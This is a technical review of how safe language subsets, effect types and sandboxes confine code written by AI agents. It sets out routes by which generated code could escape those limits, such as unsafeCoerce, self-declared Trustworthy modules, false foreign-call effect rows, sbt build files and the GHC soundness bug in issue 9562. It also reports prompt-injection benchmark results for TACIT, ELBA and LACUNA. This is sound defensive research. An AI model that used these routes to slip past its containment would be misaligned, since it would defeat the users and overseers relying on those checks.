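|---|---|---|
| Haskell | `unsafePerformIO` | Run an IO action inside a pure function |
| Haskell | `unsafeCoerce` | Treat a value of one type as a value of any other |
| Haskell | Template Haskell | Run code during compilation and use names that a module doesn't export |
| OCaml | `Obj.magic` | Treat a value of one type as a value of any other |
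| OCaml | `external` | Call a C function under any type the programmer declares |
| Koka | `unsafe-total`, `pretend-decreasing` | Drop effects from a row |
| Koka | `extern` | Call a C or JavaScript function under any row the programmer declares |
| Scala | Casts and reflection | Remove capabilities from a type |

Coercions such as `unsafeCoerce` are as dangerous as `unsafePerformIO`. `RIO a` is only a wrapper around `IO a`, so a coercion can turn any IO action into an RIO action without the hidden constructor. Template Haskell can access the constructor itself. OCaml's types don't track effects, so a host program has to rely on module boundaries instead, and `Obj.magic` breaks those boundaries.

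Language designers include escape hatches because libraries need them. Haskell's `ByteString` type behaves like an ordinary immutable string, but its implementation uses packed arrays of bytes and `unsafePerformIO` for speed. A function that remembers its earlier results needs a hidden variable to store them. To call C's `sin` from Haskell as a pure function, the programmer must assert that it is pure, since the compiler can't check. Koka has `pretend-decreasing` because its termination checker is limited. All these uses can be harmless, but only because a person has thought about them.

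Some escape hatches look like ordinary language features. Haskell's *generalised newtype deriving* gives a wrapper type the same operations as the type inside it. Terei and colleagues wrote a list module that accepts only numbers above a chosen minimum, then used this feature from outside the module to produce a list that contained -5 and 0 even though its minimum was set to 1. A host program that searched generated code for the word "unsafe" would not detect this.

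### Safe Haskell

The remedy is a *safe subset*, meaning the language without its escape hatches, which the compiler enforces. GHC has had one, called Safe Haskell, since version 7.2. For code compiled with the `Safe` option, GHC's guide lists four guarantees:

- A function with a pure type has no side effects and gives the same result every time.
- Code can use only what other modules export.
- Importing a Safe module doesn't change the meaning of existing code that doesn't depend on it.
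- Any expression that compiles in the safe subset means the same as in full Haskell.

The first two make `RIO` work as a limit. The third protects the trusted code around the generated module. Without it, a model could define a special version of a common operation and change what the host program does with its own data.

To provide these guarantees, GHC restricts the following features:

| Feature | Rule in the safe subset |
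|---|---|
| `unsafePerformIO` and `unsafeCoerce` | Code can't import the modules that export them |
| Template Haskell | Disabled |
| Generalised newtype deriving and related coercions | Disabled |
| Foreign calls | Each must have an `IO` type |
| Rewrite rules, which tell the compiler to replace one expression with another | GHC ignores any that the code defines |
| Overlapping instances, which override an operation for particular types | They can't change the behavior of existing code |

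Safe mode doesn't restrict IO itself. ezyang's blog post *Unintuitive facts about Safe Haskell* points out that it accepts a command to wipe the disk, because the type `IO ExitCode` correctly shows that the expression may have any side effect. Terei and colleagues deliberately left such restrictions to libraries such as the RIO module, because which files a program may delete depends on the application. Safe mode only ensures that code can't bypass those libraries.

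Allowing plain `IO` risks worse than lost files, because Safe code can then write to arbitrary memory through raw pointers and crash the program, as Ryan Newton showed in a 2016 exchange on the GHC developers' mailing list. Edward replied that Safe Haskell is "Safe until you allow IO" and that trying to prevent crashes beyond that point is hopeless. Such code could, in principle, also change the host program's data. A restricted monad avoids the problem because the functions that write through pointers are `IO` actions and don't fit the type `RIO ()`.

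Safe mode also can't prevent a program from hanging. According to ezyang, Haskell's own thread functions can't stop a loop that never allocates memory. A host program should therefore run generated code in a separate process that the operating system can kill.

### How trust passes through imports

If Safe code could import only other Safe code, it could hardly import anything, since even basic libraries use escape hatches internally. GHC therefore puts each module in one of three classes:

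- *Safe*: GHC has checked that the module stays within the safe subset.
- *Trustworthy*: The module may use escape hatches, but its author vouches that other code can't misuse what it exports.
- *Unsafe*: Safe code can't import the module.

Terei and colleagues took the idea partly from Modula-3, a research language of the 1980s in which an unsafe module could offer a safe interface. They added *package trust*, which lets the person who compiles the code choose whose word to accept. With package trust on, the full rule is:

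```
M is trusted   if   M is Safe
               and  every module that M imports is trusted

               or   M is Trustworthy
               and  M's package is on the user's trusted list
               and  every module that M imports with the word "safe" is trusted
```

For the notes task, the host program compiles the generated module as Safe. The module imports RIO and Prelude, Haskell's standard set of basic functions. GHC can check RIO's code directly because RIO needs no escape hatches. Prelude is Trustworthy, so GHC accepts it only because the host program trusts `base`, the package that contains it. If the generated module also imported a Trustworthy text library from a package the host program didn't trust, compilation would fail. GHC would accept a Safe library from any author because it checks the library's code.

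Package trust is off by default. In the first release, libraries that programmers had marked as Safe failed to compile for users who hadn't trusted the right packages. GHC now accepts every author's claim that a module is safe unless the user passes `-fpackage-trust`. ezyang says that anyone serious about running untrusted code should always use it.

Without package trust, a model that supplies a whole file could put `Trustworthy` at the top and use every escape hatch. GHC's guide recommends passing `-XSafe` on the command line when compiling untrusted code, because the flag overrides anything in the file. Another option, `-fno-safe-haskell`, turns the checks off, so generated code must not be able to set it.

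Safe also has a narrower meaning than the developer of a host program might expect. GHC infers that an unlabeled module is Safe if it would compile in the safe subset. Suppose the host program has an internal module with a function that turns any IO action into an RIO action. If the module contains no escape hatches, GHC would infer that it is Safe and let generated code import it. Terei and colleagues warn about this kind of function and recommend labeling such modules Unsafe by hand.

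How much the rule achieves depends on how many modules someone has to vouch for. In 2012, Terei and colleagues had to mark 59 modules of `base`, about two thirds of the package, as Trustworthy. On Hackage, Haskell's public package collection, GHC inferred that 27% of more than 14,000 modules were Safe. Most of the rest failed because of their imports rather than their own code. When Terei and colleagues kept the restrictions on language features but allowed any import, 83% of packages compiled.

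In a comment on ezyang's post, Omari Norman reported that common libraries for dates and text patterns had no Trustworthy label, so every module that imported them was unsafe too. One workaround is to write a small Trustworthy module that exports only the functions a program needs. Writing such modules is tedious in ordinary programming, but it suits a host program, whose developers should choose those functions carefully anyway.

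### Scala's safe mode

Scala 3 has a similar subset, still experimental, that TACIT uses for all generated code. Odersky and colleagues list six rules:

1. No unchecked casts or pattern matches.
2. No features from the module `caps.unsafe`.
3. No `@unchecked` annotations, which silence compiler checks.
4. No reflection, which lets a running program inspect and call code by name.
5. Capture checking must be on, along with checks on null values and on changes to memory.
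6. Code may use global objects and functions only if they are themselves safe.

The first four keep code from removing a capability from a type. The fifth ensures that types list every capability, so that a plain arrow means a pure function. The sixth keeps code from calling library functions whose effects don't appear in any type. Most of Scala's standard library remains available. The exceptions include the global `println`, which TACIT replaces with its own version.

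Scala's counterpart to Trustworthy is the annotation `@assumeSafe`. Odersky and colleagues give the example of a class that stores a function's earlier results in a mutable table. For `shorten`, such a class could be:

```
@assumeSafe
class ShortenCache:
  @untrackedCaptures
  private var seen = Map.empty[String, String]

  def get(text: String): String =
    if !seen.contains(text) then
      seen = seen.updated(text, shorten(text))
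    seen(text)
```

Updating the table is a side effect that the type doesn't show. It is harmless because the table holds only results of `shorten`, which is pure, so callers can't tell whether a result was stored or newly computed. The programmer who adds `@assumeSafe` has to verify this argument, because the compiler doesn't. None of the six rules explicitly bars generated code from using the annotation, so a host program should make sure that the compiler rejects generated code that does.

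Another annotation, `@rejectSafe`, hides individual members of a class from safe code, while Safe Haskell can only accept or refuse whole modules. Terei and colleagues considered labeling individual functions, which would have given clearer error messages, but decided that it would change the language too much.

Researchers have given machine-checked proofs that the basic type system for capture checking is sound. Odersky and colleagues say that a further proof would be needed to show that safe mode does what they want.

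Koka and OCaml don't seem to have a comparable mode. A host program can withhold the modules that contain `unsafe-total` or `Obj.magic`, but generated code can use `extern` and `external` without an import because they are part of the languages' syntax. The host program would need to parse the code and reject any such declaration. Terei and colleagues mention Emily, a 2006 research project that built a restricted form of OCaml.

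### Does Safe Haskell close the loophole?

Zhou and colleagues deal with Haskell's escape hatches in a footnote. They say that security researchers closed this loophole long ago with Safe Haskell, and that a compiler option can confine generated code to the safe subset. GHC's own developers have been less confident. Terei and colleagues say in their conclusion that they "can offer no formal guarantee" that they have closed all the loopholes, because GHC is too complex.

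A *soundness bug* is a mistake in the type checker that makes it accept a program whose type is false. *Type families + hs-boot files = unsafeCoerce*, issue 9562 on the GHC compiler's tracker, describes one in which two legitimate features, used together across separately compiled modules, let a program convert any value to any type. According to the report, the bug persists even when the main module is declared Safe. In February 2017, the tracker still listed it as new and high priority.

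The bug became an argument for removing Safe Haskell. Richard Eisenberg (2021), a GHC developer, asked on the mailing list Haskell-Cafe whether anyone relied on it. Eisenberg cited issue 9562 as evidence that GHC doesn't deliver all the promised guarantees. People with limited time also had to maintain the feature's hundreds or perhaps thousands of lines of delicate code.

Four days later, Eisenberg had started a proposal to remove Safe Haskell but decided that it needed renovation instead. Eisenberg compared it to a crumbling rampart along two sides of a camp, which does little good until someone repairs it and builds the other two sides. The renovation would make sense only as part of a larger security effort, which Eisenberg didn't offer to lead. In the same thread, Bertram Felgenhauer observed that soundness bugs are terrible anyway, but Safe Haskell turns them from code that people shouldn't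 write into potential security problems. Felgenhauer also asked whether anyone kept a list of these bugs.

The debate resumed in December 2022, when a contributor named Hécate proposed either deprecating Safe Haskell or investing heavily in it. One weakness in the design is that Safe mode allows every language extension not on its list of forbidden ones. Hécate gave the example of DerivingVia, which can break module boundaries but was missing from the list until May 2021. Koka's closed rows avoid this kind of mistake because they exclude any new label by default.

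Hécate suggested keeping the restriction on IO and dropping strict type safety. In *Deprecating Safe Haskell, or heavily investing in it?*, Smith (2022) correctly replied that this is impossible, because a restricted monad works only if code can't get around its type. Smith also argued that labels in source code can never compromise safety, since only the user decides which packages to trust, but this is true only when package trust is on. Smith, who had used Safe Haskell in 2011 and 2012, still thought its drawbacks outweighed its benefits.

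Participants in a forum thread with the same title, *Deprecating Safe Haskell, or heavily investing in it?*, mostly wanted to drop Safe Haskell. One proposed deprecating it over three releases and then removing it. Several others preferred operating-system sandboxes, including one who runs students' code and thinks that a partial solution is no solution. Another suggested giving untrusted code access to only one carefully designed package, in which case even plain IO would be safe. Terei and colleagues had considered a similar design, with a list of permitted imports and no foreign calls, but thought it would add complexity for little benefit. A host program in OCaml has to do something close to this.

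As of late 2026, GHC's developers still maintain Safe Haskell but have not overhauled it, and the user guide documents it without a deprecation notice. In September 2025, they changed how the compiler loads module information when it checks safe imports (GHC, 2025). In May 2026, a change in GHC's merge queue replaced Trustworthy labels in `base` with Safe ones where possible, so fewer modules rely on their author's assurance that they are safe (GHC, 2026).

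Zhou and colleagues are therefore right about the documented escape hatches but too confident in the compiler. Their design reduces the risk because a model using ELBA writes a single expression. The bug in issue 9562 needs declarations in several modules, which an expression can't contain. A coding agent that writes whole projects can combine many more language features. Anyone who relies on Safe mode for such an agent should find out which soundness bugs affect their version of GHC and add a sandbox.

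### Calls into other languages

When a program calls a function written in C, the type checker sees only the type that somebody declared for it. In Koka, the declaration of `send` might be:

```
extern send(address : string, text : string) : <exn,net> ()
  c "send_text"
```

The last line names the C function, and Koka does not check the row `<exn,net>` against what that function does. The compiler would also have accepted `total ()`, which would have given the bad version of the notes program the same type as the good one. A model that could write its own declarations could deliberately declare the wrong effects without supplying any C code, because every program already has access to C functions that run shell commands.

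Safe Haskell has a better rule for untrusted code. It lets generated code declare foreign calls but requires each to have an `IO` type, in effect assuming that C code might do anything. Such a call can't become part of an `RIO ()` program. In the 2012 survey of Hackage, 268 packages failed to compile under the language restrictions, but only 33 of them failed because of this rule, so it excludes little ordinary code.

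An accurate declaration doesn't protect against mistakes in the C code. Suppose `shorten` calls a trusted C library to split text into paragraphs, and the library has a bug that makes it write past the end of a buffer. A specially prepared notes.txt could then overwrite other memory in the process, perhaps including the list of files that `pathOK` accepts. No effect type describes this overwrite, because the function's author didn't know about the bug. Data from outside can trigger it even if the generated program contains nothing malicious.

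### Child processes

A coding agent has to run other programs, such as compilers and test suites. These start as separate processes, often written in other languages, and the types of the program that starts them don't describe what they do.

TACIT handles this with the function `requestExecPermission`, which takes a list of commands and provides a capability to run only those. Odersky and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee for external commands is only as good as the list. They recommend listing specific safe commands, such as `git diff` and Scala's build tool `sbt`, and adding a sandbox where security is critical.

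Even those examples are less safe than they look, because the permissions are each reasonable alone but allow nearly anything when combined. An `sbt` build file is Scala code, which `sbt` runs outside TACIT's safe mode. If an agent can write to the project folder and run `sbt`, it can put the `send` line in the build file. `git diff` shows changes between versions of a file, but a repository's settings can make it start another program.

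The host program can avoid this by protecting build files and repository settings the same way it protects its signatures. It can also offer a narrower operation, such as `run-tests`, whose handler starts the build in a sandbox without network access. The effect row then shows that the program runs tests, and the sandbox limits what the tests can do.

### Code that runs during compilation

Compiling a program can itself run code, even though effect types are supposed to stop a bad program before it starts. Template Haskell runs code during compilation, and that code can perform IO. GHC also has an option that passes each source file through a user-chosen program before compiling it. If a malicious file could set this option, it could attack the machine during compilation or change the source code to turn Safe mode off.

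GHC's guide says that Safe Haskell doesn't protect against this. For untrusted code that nobody has read, it recommends compiling with `-XSafe` and `-fpackage-trust`, in a sandbox or under an account with very few permissions.

Terei and colleagues thought it would be enough to disable a short list of features in GHC. The list includes Template Haskell, outside preprocessors, and GHC's support for the C preprocessor, which can read files it shouldn't by copying their text into the program. But they note that Haskell packages can include their own build programs, which normally need to read and write files and would be difficult to make safe without a sandbox. A program can also make the type checker take exponentially long, but a time limit deals with that.

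ELBA avoids this problem because the model supplies only single expressions. An agent that writes a complete package can include its own build program, so the host program should compile the agent's modules in a sandbox.

### What a sandbox adds

An operating-system sandbox applies to a whole process, so it also covers code that hasn't been type-checked. Forum participants recommend the Linux tools bubblewrap, which restricts a program's view of the file system, and seccomp, which filters its requests to the operating system. If such a sandbox blocks the network, code that exploits a soundness bug can't send the notes, and neither can a faulty C library or a child process, which inherits the restrictions.

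WebAssembly, a format for compiled code that supports many source languages, including C, provides a different kind of sandbox. A WebAssembly module has its own block of memory and can't reach anything outside it except through functions that the host program supplies. If the host program supplies only `load` and `save`, the module can't open a network connection. This resembles withholding OCaml's standard library, but it also works for C code. A bug in the module that overwrites memory can damage the module's own data but not the host program's.

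Neither kind of sandbox can monitor what happens inside the code it contains. If the notes program as a whole may use the network, a sandbox can't stop `shorten` from using it too. It also can't track data from a permitted read to a permitted request, as in the earlier example of the private key and the grammar server. Odersky and colleagues include WebAssembly in this criticism and regard types and sandboxes as complementary, as do Zhou and colleagues.

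The table compares the two on several faults. In it, the sandbox allows one folder and one server, and the types have the finer bounds described in the previous section.

| Fault | Type checker | Sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| The program sends the notes to an unknown address | Rejects it before the run | Blocks it during the run |
| A soundness bug hides the same request | Misses it | Blocks it |
| A faulty C library reads the user's login key outside the folder | Misses it | Blocks it |
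| A build file starts another program | Misses it | Limits what that program can reach, if the build runs inside |
| The program overwrites notes.txt | Rejects it before the run | Misses it |
| The program sends secret text to the permitted server | Rejects it before the run | Misses it |

The position of the sandbox also matters. ELBA and TACIT run generated code inside a larger process that needs some permissions for its own work. ELBA, for example, contacts the model provider whenever generated code calls `subagent`. A sandbox around the whole process has to allow that connection, so generated code that escaped its type could use it too. Running the generated code in a separate process that can communicate only with the host program is safer, but it takes more work because every operation has to cross between processes. One forum participant estimates that offering users an ordinary Haskell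 library is two or three orders of magnitude easier than building such an interface. That is only a guess, but it helps explain why people want language-level protection.

### The code that remains trusted

Code is *trusted* here if a fault in it could break the guarantee, whether or not anyone has good reason to rely on it. For TACIT, Odersky and colleagues explicitly trust the Scala compiler, the TACIT library, the runtime that executes the code, and the local model that processes secret text. They don't trust anything the agent writes or reads, or the agent's main model, which they assume might cooperate fully with an attacker.

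For a host program that runs generated code in any of these languages, the list is longer:

| Trusted code | What a fault could do |
|---|---|
| The type checker and the safe-subset check | Accept a program whose type is false |
| The rest of the compiler, and the runtime | Make a correct program do something else |
| Library modules marked Trustworthy or `@assumeSafe`, or with hand-written effect rows | Hide a side effect |
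| The host program's bound, handlers and path checks | Allow an action that the user didn't want |
| C libraries | Corrupt memory, or have effects that their declared types omit |
| External commands on the permitted list | Do anything the sandbox allows |
| The operating system and the sandbox | Let any of the other faults affect the rest of the machine |

The code written to enforce a restriction for a particular task can be very small. Terei and colleagues built a website where strangers could run Haskell code, and a six-line monad kept that code from performing any IO. Those six lines depend on all of GHC and its runtime, which no one has proved correct. A forum participant makes this point by contrasting GHC with CakeML, a language whose compiler is proved to produce machine code that behaves like the source program.

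## Tests on model-written code: attacks, tasks completed and retries

The last of the five premises is that models can write programs that pass the check and still do the job. Two research groups tested this in 2026, each on its own systems. In Lausanne, Odersky and colleagues tested TACIT, and an overlapping team, Zhao and colleagues, tested LACUNA, both with Scala programs. In San Diego, Zhou and colleagues tested ELBA with Haskell programs.

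The tests measure how often attacks succeed and how often the agent completes the user's task. Much of the data comes from AgentDojo, a benchmark that gives an agent simulated tools for banking, office work, Slack messages or travel and hides an attacker's instructions in the data the tools return. Both groups compare their systems with CaMeL, a 2025 defense without a static type checker. In CaMeL, one model writes a whole program in a restricted form of Python before it receives any outside data. A second model, which has no tools, reads the data, and an interpreter tracks where each value came from.

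### Attempts to leak secrets

Odersky and colleagues gave agents a small Scala project with a folder of secrets, including API keys (passwords that programs use) and confidential documents. They wrote 12 ordinary tasks, such as summarizing a confidential incident report, and 10 prompt injections. Some injections were as simple as a request in a developer's notes, while others imitated system messages. They paired every task with every injection, for a total of 120 trials. In 11 more trials, the user asked for the secrets in the prompt, either openly or while posing as someone with authority.

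Each model went through all 131 trials twice, once with the secrets as plain strings and once with them in TACIT's `Classified` wrapper, which lets code transform a value without revealing it. A trial counted as secure if no secret appeared in the agent's output.

| Model | Kind of trial | Secure with the wrapper | Secure with plain strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Injection | 120 of 120 | 120 of 120 |
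| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Malicious prompt | 11 of 11 | 9 of 11 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | Injection | 120 of 120 | 117 of 120 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | Malicious prompt | 11 of 11 | 3 of 11 |

With plain strings, 98.5% of Sonnet's trials and 91.6% of MiniMax's were secure. These totals overstate how safe the unprotected agents were, because most trials were injections, which rarely worked. When the user's prompt was malicious, MiniMax revealed secrets in 8 of 11 trials.

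The wrapper didn't reduce the number of completed tasks. Sonnet gave a correct answer in 99.2% of the injection trials with the wrapper and 83.3% without it, and MiniMax did so in 90.0% with it and 88.3% without it. These results don't show that types make agents more capable. Odersky and colleagues suggest that Sonnet's lower score without the wrapper may be an artifact, because Sonnet often ran out of turns or time and sometimes stopped to warn the user about an injection. Many users would want that warning, but the benchmark counts it as a failure.

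### Injections that the model obeys

Standard attacks no longer reveal much about the strongest models. Zhou and colleagues ran ELBA and CaMeL on AgentDojo's Slack suite, which pairs 21 user tasks with 5 attacker goals to make 105 combinations. They used four models and three styles of injection. Every attack failed against both systems, even with the security policies turned off.

The policies are still needed because attackers adapt. Zhou and colleagues point to GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated system for attacking its own models, which consistently got past GPT-5.5's defenses. They therefore simulated an injection that always takes over a sub-agent. In ELBA, agents read all outside data through sub-agents, which normally receive a task and some data. Whenever the data contained an injection, the modified system deleted the task, so the sub-agent had only the attacker's text to follow.

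Each model ran the 105 combinations seven times, for a total of 735 runs with policies and 735 without:

| Model | Injections resisted, no policies | Injections resisted, policies | Tasks completed, no policies | Tasks completed, policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 425 | 735 | 523 | 351 |
| Opus 4.8 | 460 | 735 | 557 | 312 |
| GPT 5.4 | 621 | 735 | 558 | 338 |
| Sonnet 5 | 540 | 735 | 494 | 294 |

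Without policies, between 16% and 42% of the injections succeeded, depending on the model. The policies stopped all of them, but the models each completed 172 to 245 fewer tasks, which lowered their completion rates by 23 to 33 percentage points.

This is the most informative of the security tests because the two conditions use the same agent, language and tasks, and differ only in the policy. It's still not quite the worst case, since the attacker's text was written for ordinary agents and wasn't designed to do harm within ELBA's rules.

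### What a perfect score means

The result of 735 out of 735 follows from how ELBA works. If the library blocks a program from sending messages after it has read untrusted text, the block holds however persuasive the text is. Zhou and colleagues give no confidence interval for this result because the enforcement is deterministic.

As a purely statistical result, a perfect score would be much weaker. Suppose each of TACIT's 131 trials had the same independent chance p of a leak. The largest p that would still give no leaks at least 5% of the time satisfies:

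```
(1 - p)^131 = 0.05      so   p ≈ 0.023
```

A leak rate of 2.3% would be disastrous if an attacker could try thousands of times. The case for TACIT depends on its compiler and library being correct, and the trials show only that the compiler and library worked on the programs two models wrote.

In the full AgentDojo benchmark, one of 1,926 injection trials succeeded against TACIT. The user had asked the agent to book a hotel, and the attacker had planted a recommendation for a different one in the reviews. The agent booked the right hotel but quoted the reviews to the user, including the planted text. The policy allows public reviews to reach the user, so the agent didn't violate it, and Odersky and colleagues attribute the result to AgentDojo's scoring, which checks for matching text. That's fair, although a user might still act on the false recommendation.

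ELBA's perfect score also depended on some human judgment. AgentDojo's automatic scoring counted 29 of the 2,940 runs with policies as successful attacks because the agent had opened a particular web page. Zhou and colleagues checked all 29 by hand and found no violations. Their policy lets an agent open a fixed address if the address contains no private data and the agent has not yet read anything sensitive.

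Attacks on LACUNA succeeded in eight of 1,898 trials, seven of them with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Zhao and colleagues consider this consistent with a known limit of their design, which is that an attacker can still persuade the model to misuse a capability that is in scope.

In the published code for TACIT's AgentDojo tests, the `Classified` wrapper is supposed to accept only pure functions, but according to the model's instructions, side effects inside those functions run immediately. The type listed for `sendMoney`, the banking function that makes a payment, requires no capability. If the compiler therefore treats `sendMoney` as pure, generated code could call it from inside the wrapper.

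That would explain how an agent could pay a bill it wasn't allowed to read. It would also mean that the protection in these tests came mainly from keeping injected text away from the agent, and that a planted account number could redirect a payment without causing a type error. The second premise, that every action that matters appears in a type or passes through a handler, would then have failed because of how the banking tools were described to the compiler, not because of a flaw in the type system.

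### Tasks that the policies rule out

ELBA's Slack policy lowers an agent's privileges to those of the least trusted source it has read. It uses LIO, the library that labels data while a program runs. The rule is simple and strict, and it blocks many honest tasks. The table shows how many of the 21 user tasks each system completed when there was no attack:

| System | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 | GPT 5.4 | Sonnet 5 |
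|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELBA, no policies | 18 | 16 | 16 | 14 |
| ELBA, policies | 10 | 9 | 10 | 8 |
| CaMeL, no policies | 15 | 16 | 17 | 13 |
| CaMeL, policies | 5 | 6 | 5 | 4 |

With policies on, ELBA completes about twice as many tasks as CaMeL. These differences are uncertain because there are only 21 tasks, but the attack runs, which cover 105 combinations, show the same pattern. Under the first style of attack, for example, Opus 4.7 completed the task in 52 of the 105 combinations with ELBA and 24 with CaMeL (95% confidence interval for the difference: 17 to 35 percentage points). Without policies, ELBA's advantage is smaller, and with GPT 5.4 there is no clear difference.

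Zhou and colleagues attribute the advantage to ELBA's ability to read data and then write more code in response, whereas CaMeL must plan everything in advance. ELBA takes about three times as long because of the extra calls to the model.

Even so, ELBA with policies completes fewer than half of the Slack tasks, which leaves a lot for a person to approve or do by hand. But this result is weak evidence about simpler bounds. A program that may only read notes.txt and write summary.txt never has to combine trusted and untrusted messages, so a bound on its effects should block far fewer legitimate tasks.

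TACIT and LACUNA don't have a clear advantage over CaMeL. This table gives the percentage of tasks each system completed in AgentDojo's four suites:

| Suite | Model | CaMeL | TACIT | LACUNA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.8 | 56.9 | 63.2 |
| Banking | o4-mini-high | 62.5 | 59.0 | 66.0 |
| Workspace | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8 | 50.5 | 56.3 |
| Workspace | o4-mini-high | 81.4 | 52.9 | 55.5 |
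| Slack | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48.6 | 40.0 | 42.9 |
| Slack | o4-mini-high | 68.6 | 47.6 | 49.5 |
| Travel | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.4 | 64.3 | 63.6 |
| Travel | o4-mini-high | 74.3 | 68.6 | 71.4 |

Odersky and colleagues describe TACIT's results as comparable to CaMeL's. This is right for banking, but with o4-mini-high, TACIT scores 29 points lower than CaMeL on the workspace suite and 21 points lower on Slack. One likely reason is that TACIT's workspace tools return nearly all emails, calendar entries and files as `Classified` values, so the agent can't read an email and decide what to do based on its contents. CaMeL's 1.4% on travel with Gemini favors TACIT, but it looks like a failure specific to that model.

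Another weakness of the comparison is that the CaMeL figures come from CaMeL's own paper, not a new run. When Zhou and colleagues ran CaMeL on Slack with newer models, it completed 19% to 29% of the tasks with policies and 62% to 81% without. The table's figures of 48.6% and 68.6% are closer to the results without policies, so the systems in the table may not have been under equally strict rules.

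### Typed programs compared with tool calls

An agent under these checks has to write a program where an ordinary agent would call one tool at a time. Both Lausanne papers measured the cost of this on τ²-bench, in which an agent handles customer-service requests from a simulated customer. They used different models, but both covered the airline and retail domains:

| System | Model | Airline, tool calls | Airline, typed code | Retail, tool calls | Retail, typed code |
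|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TACIT | gpt-oss-120b | 43.8% | 45.2% | 53.3% | 57.0% |
| TACIT | MiniMax M2.5 | 58.4% | 61.0% | 75.1% | 77.5% |
| TACIT | DeepSeek V3.2 | 57.8% | 58.6% | 74.6% | 75.5% |
| LACUNA | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 75.5% | 70.0% | 80.9% | 58.8% |
| LACUNA | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 56.0% | 38.0% | 52.6% | 43.9% |

Typed code did better in every case with TACIT, by 0.8 to 3.7 points, but worse in every case with LACUNA. Across the four domains LACUNA covered, DeepSeek V4 Flash solved 76.0% of 392 tasks with typed code and 90.0% with tool calls. That is a difference of about 55 tasks, though Zhao and colleagues call the results "on par".

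TACIT keeps the usual agent loop and gives the model one tool that runs a piece of Scala. In LACUNA, the model's code also controls the loop, including when to call the model again, and must fit the types of the surrounding program. LACUNA's agents also ran with reasoning turned off, as did the tool-calling agents they were compared with. Any of this, or the choice of models, could explain the opposite results, so they don't show that typed code in general helps or hurts.

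TACIT's gains may not come from types at all, because the experiment replaced tool calls with code and added type checking at the same time. Odersky and colleagues credit the typed results and the compiler's error messages, but testing that explanation would require a third group of agents that wrote unchecked Python. The gains are averages of ten runs per task.

On SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real bug reports from GitHub, MiniMax M2.5 fixed 41.7% of the bugs with TACIT and 43.3% with ordinary tools, a difference of five bugs. Odersky and colleagues think some shell commands were less natural for the agent to express through TACIT's library.

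In this test, TACIT checked the Scala code that the agent used to search and edit each project. The projects are in Python, and each fix was text that the Scala code wrote to a file. If a fix had included a line that sends private data somewhere, TACIT would have accepted it, and the line would have run whenever someone ran the repaired program. The test is therefore not evidence about checking the software that agents write.

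Zhao and colleagues also ran LACUNA on BrowseComp-Plus, a set of 830 difficult research questions about a fixed collection of documents. The best of three small models answered 27.1% correctly. The researchers conclude that type checking does not reduce accuracy, but they did not run the test without the checks, so the result shows only that the system can carry out long searches.

### The bibliography test

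ELBA's bibliography task tests a different kind of limit. Zhou and colleagues asked agents to write a file of citations for each of 100 computer science topics. One agent used ELBA, whose `Trusted` type accepts only entries from the DBLP database. The other, an ordinary agent with a web search tool, wrote the citations from search results and memory. Both used Sonnet 5. A citation counted as hallucinated if its authors, year or DOI was wrong.

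The ordinary agent hallucinated 19 of 1,002 citations, while ELBA's agent hallucinated none of 925. The ordinary agent also made about four times as many model calls and used 65 times as many input tokens, presumably because it had to read material that ELBA's agent could process in code.

The zero again follows from the type, provided DBLP's records are correct. But the comparison overstates what the type contributed, because ELBA's agent also had direct access to a clean database. An untyped agent with the same database functions would probably have made fewer than 19 mistakes. The test didn't measure whether the citations were relevant to the topic.

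### How often the compiler says no

Each failed check costs another request to the model. For the stronger models this cost was small:

| System and test | How often programs failed the check |
|---|---|
| TACIT, τ²-bench | 0.3% to 7.9% of programs needed a retry |
| ELBA, AgentDojo | 0.13 retries per run on average; 7 of 2,688 runs used up their retries |
| LACUNA, BrowseComp-Plus | 8.6% of programs rejected |
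| LACUNA, τ²-bench retail, DeepSeek V4 Flash | 22.4% of programs rejected |
| LACUNA, τ²-bench telecom, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 89% of programs rejected |

In TACIT, a program that failed usually passed after one or two more attempts, and the compiler took less than a second. Retries took up 3.4% of ELBA's running time.

The recurring errors that Odersky and colleagues describe on τ²-bench were mostly ordinary Scala mistakes. Models used a possibly null value without checking it, or wrote a price as `$50` in a string where Scala needs `$$50`. A better error message or a line in the instructions could prevent many of these.

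When the check rejects 89% of a model's programs, it still keeps bad programs from running, but the agent hardly makes progress. The same model had only 3.2% of its programs rejected in the retail domain, so a model's average skill in Scala wouldn't be enough to predict how it will do on a new task. A host program should probably measure the rejection rate for its own tasks and switch to a stronger model, or a simpler bound, if the rate gets too high.

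### Whether models know these languages well enough

Models have seen far more Python than Haskell, OCaml or Scala. Lang, Lang and colleagues (2026), in *Perish or Flourish?*, measured the effect with 721 programming puzzles from the website LeetCode. GPT-5 had one attempt at each, with its reasoning turned off:

| Result | Haskell | OCaml | Scala | Java |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passed all tests | 42.3% | 52.2% | 58.4% | 61.1% |
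| Did not compile | 24.3% | 13.7% | 9.3% | 4.6% |

Nearly a quarter of the Haskell programs didn't compile, about five times the rate for Java. When Lang and colleagues told GPT-5 to correct its solutions, it solved only 14 more puzzles in Haskell, 20 in OCaml and 11 in Scala. They also found models using mutable variables and `IO` in Haskell and OCaml code where pure functions would do. In Haskell, the unnecessary `IO` would break a limit that allows only pure code.

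Those figures are too pessimistic for current agents, which can reason, run tests and correct their errors. In *The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing* (2026), Wu, Anderson and Guha gave five newer models 100 contest problems in Python, Java, Rust and OCaml. The agents could see all the tests and had up to 40 turns. Accuracy barely depended on the language, except that Gemma 4, a small open model, did much worse in OCaml.

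On the same problem, the models used 1.28 to 1.69 times as many tokens in OCaml as in Python, and more of their work went into fixing errors. Of Gemma's failed OCaml versions, 92% did not compile. On one problem, it had the right algorithm but kept going back to the same two broken programs until it identified the type error. Wu and colleagues also saw models solve a problem in Python first and then translate the solution.

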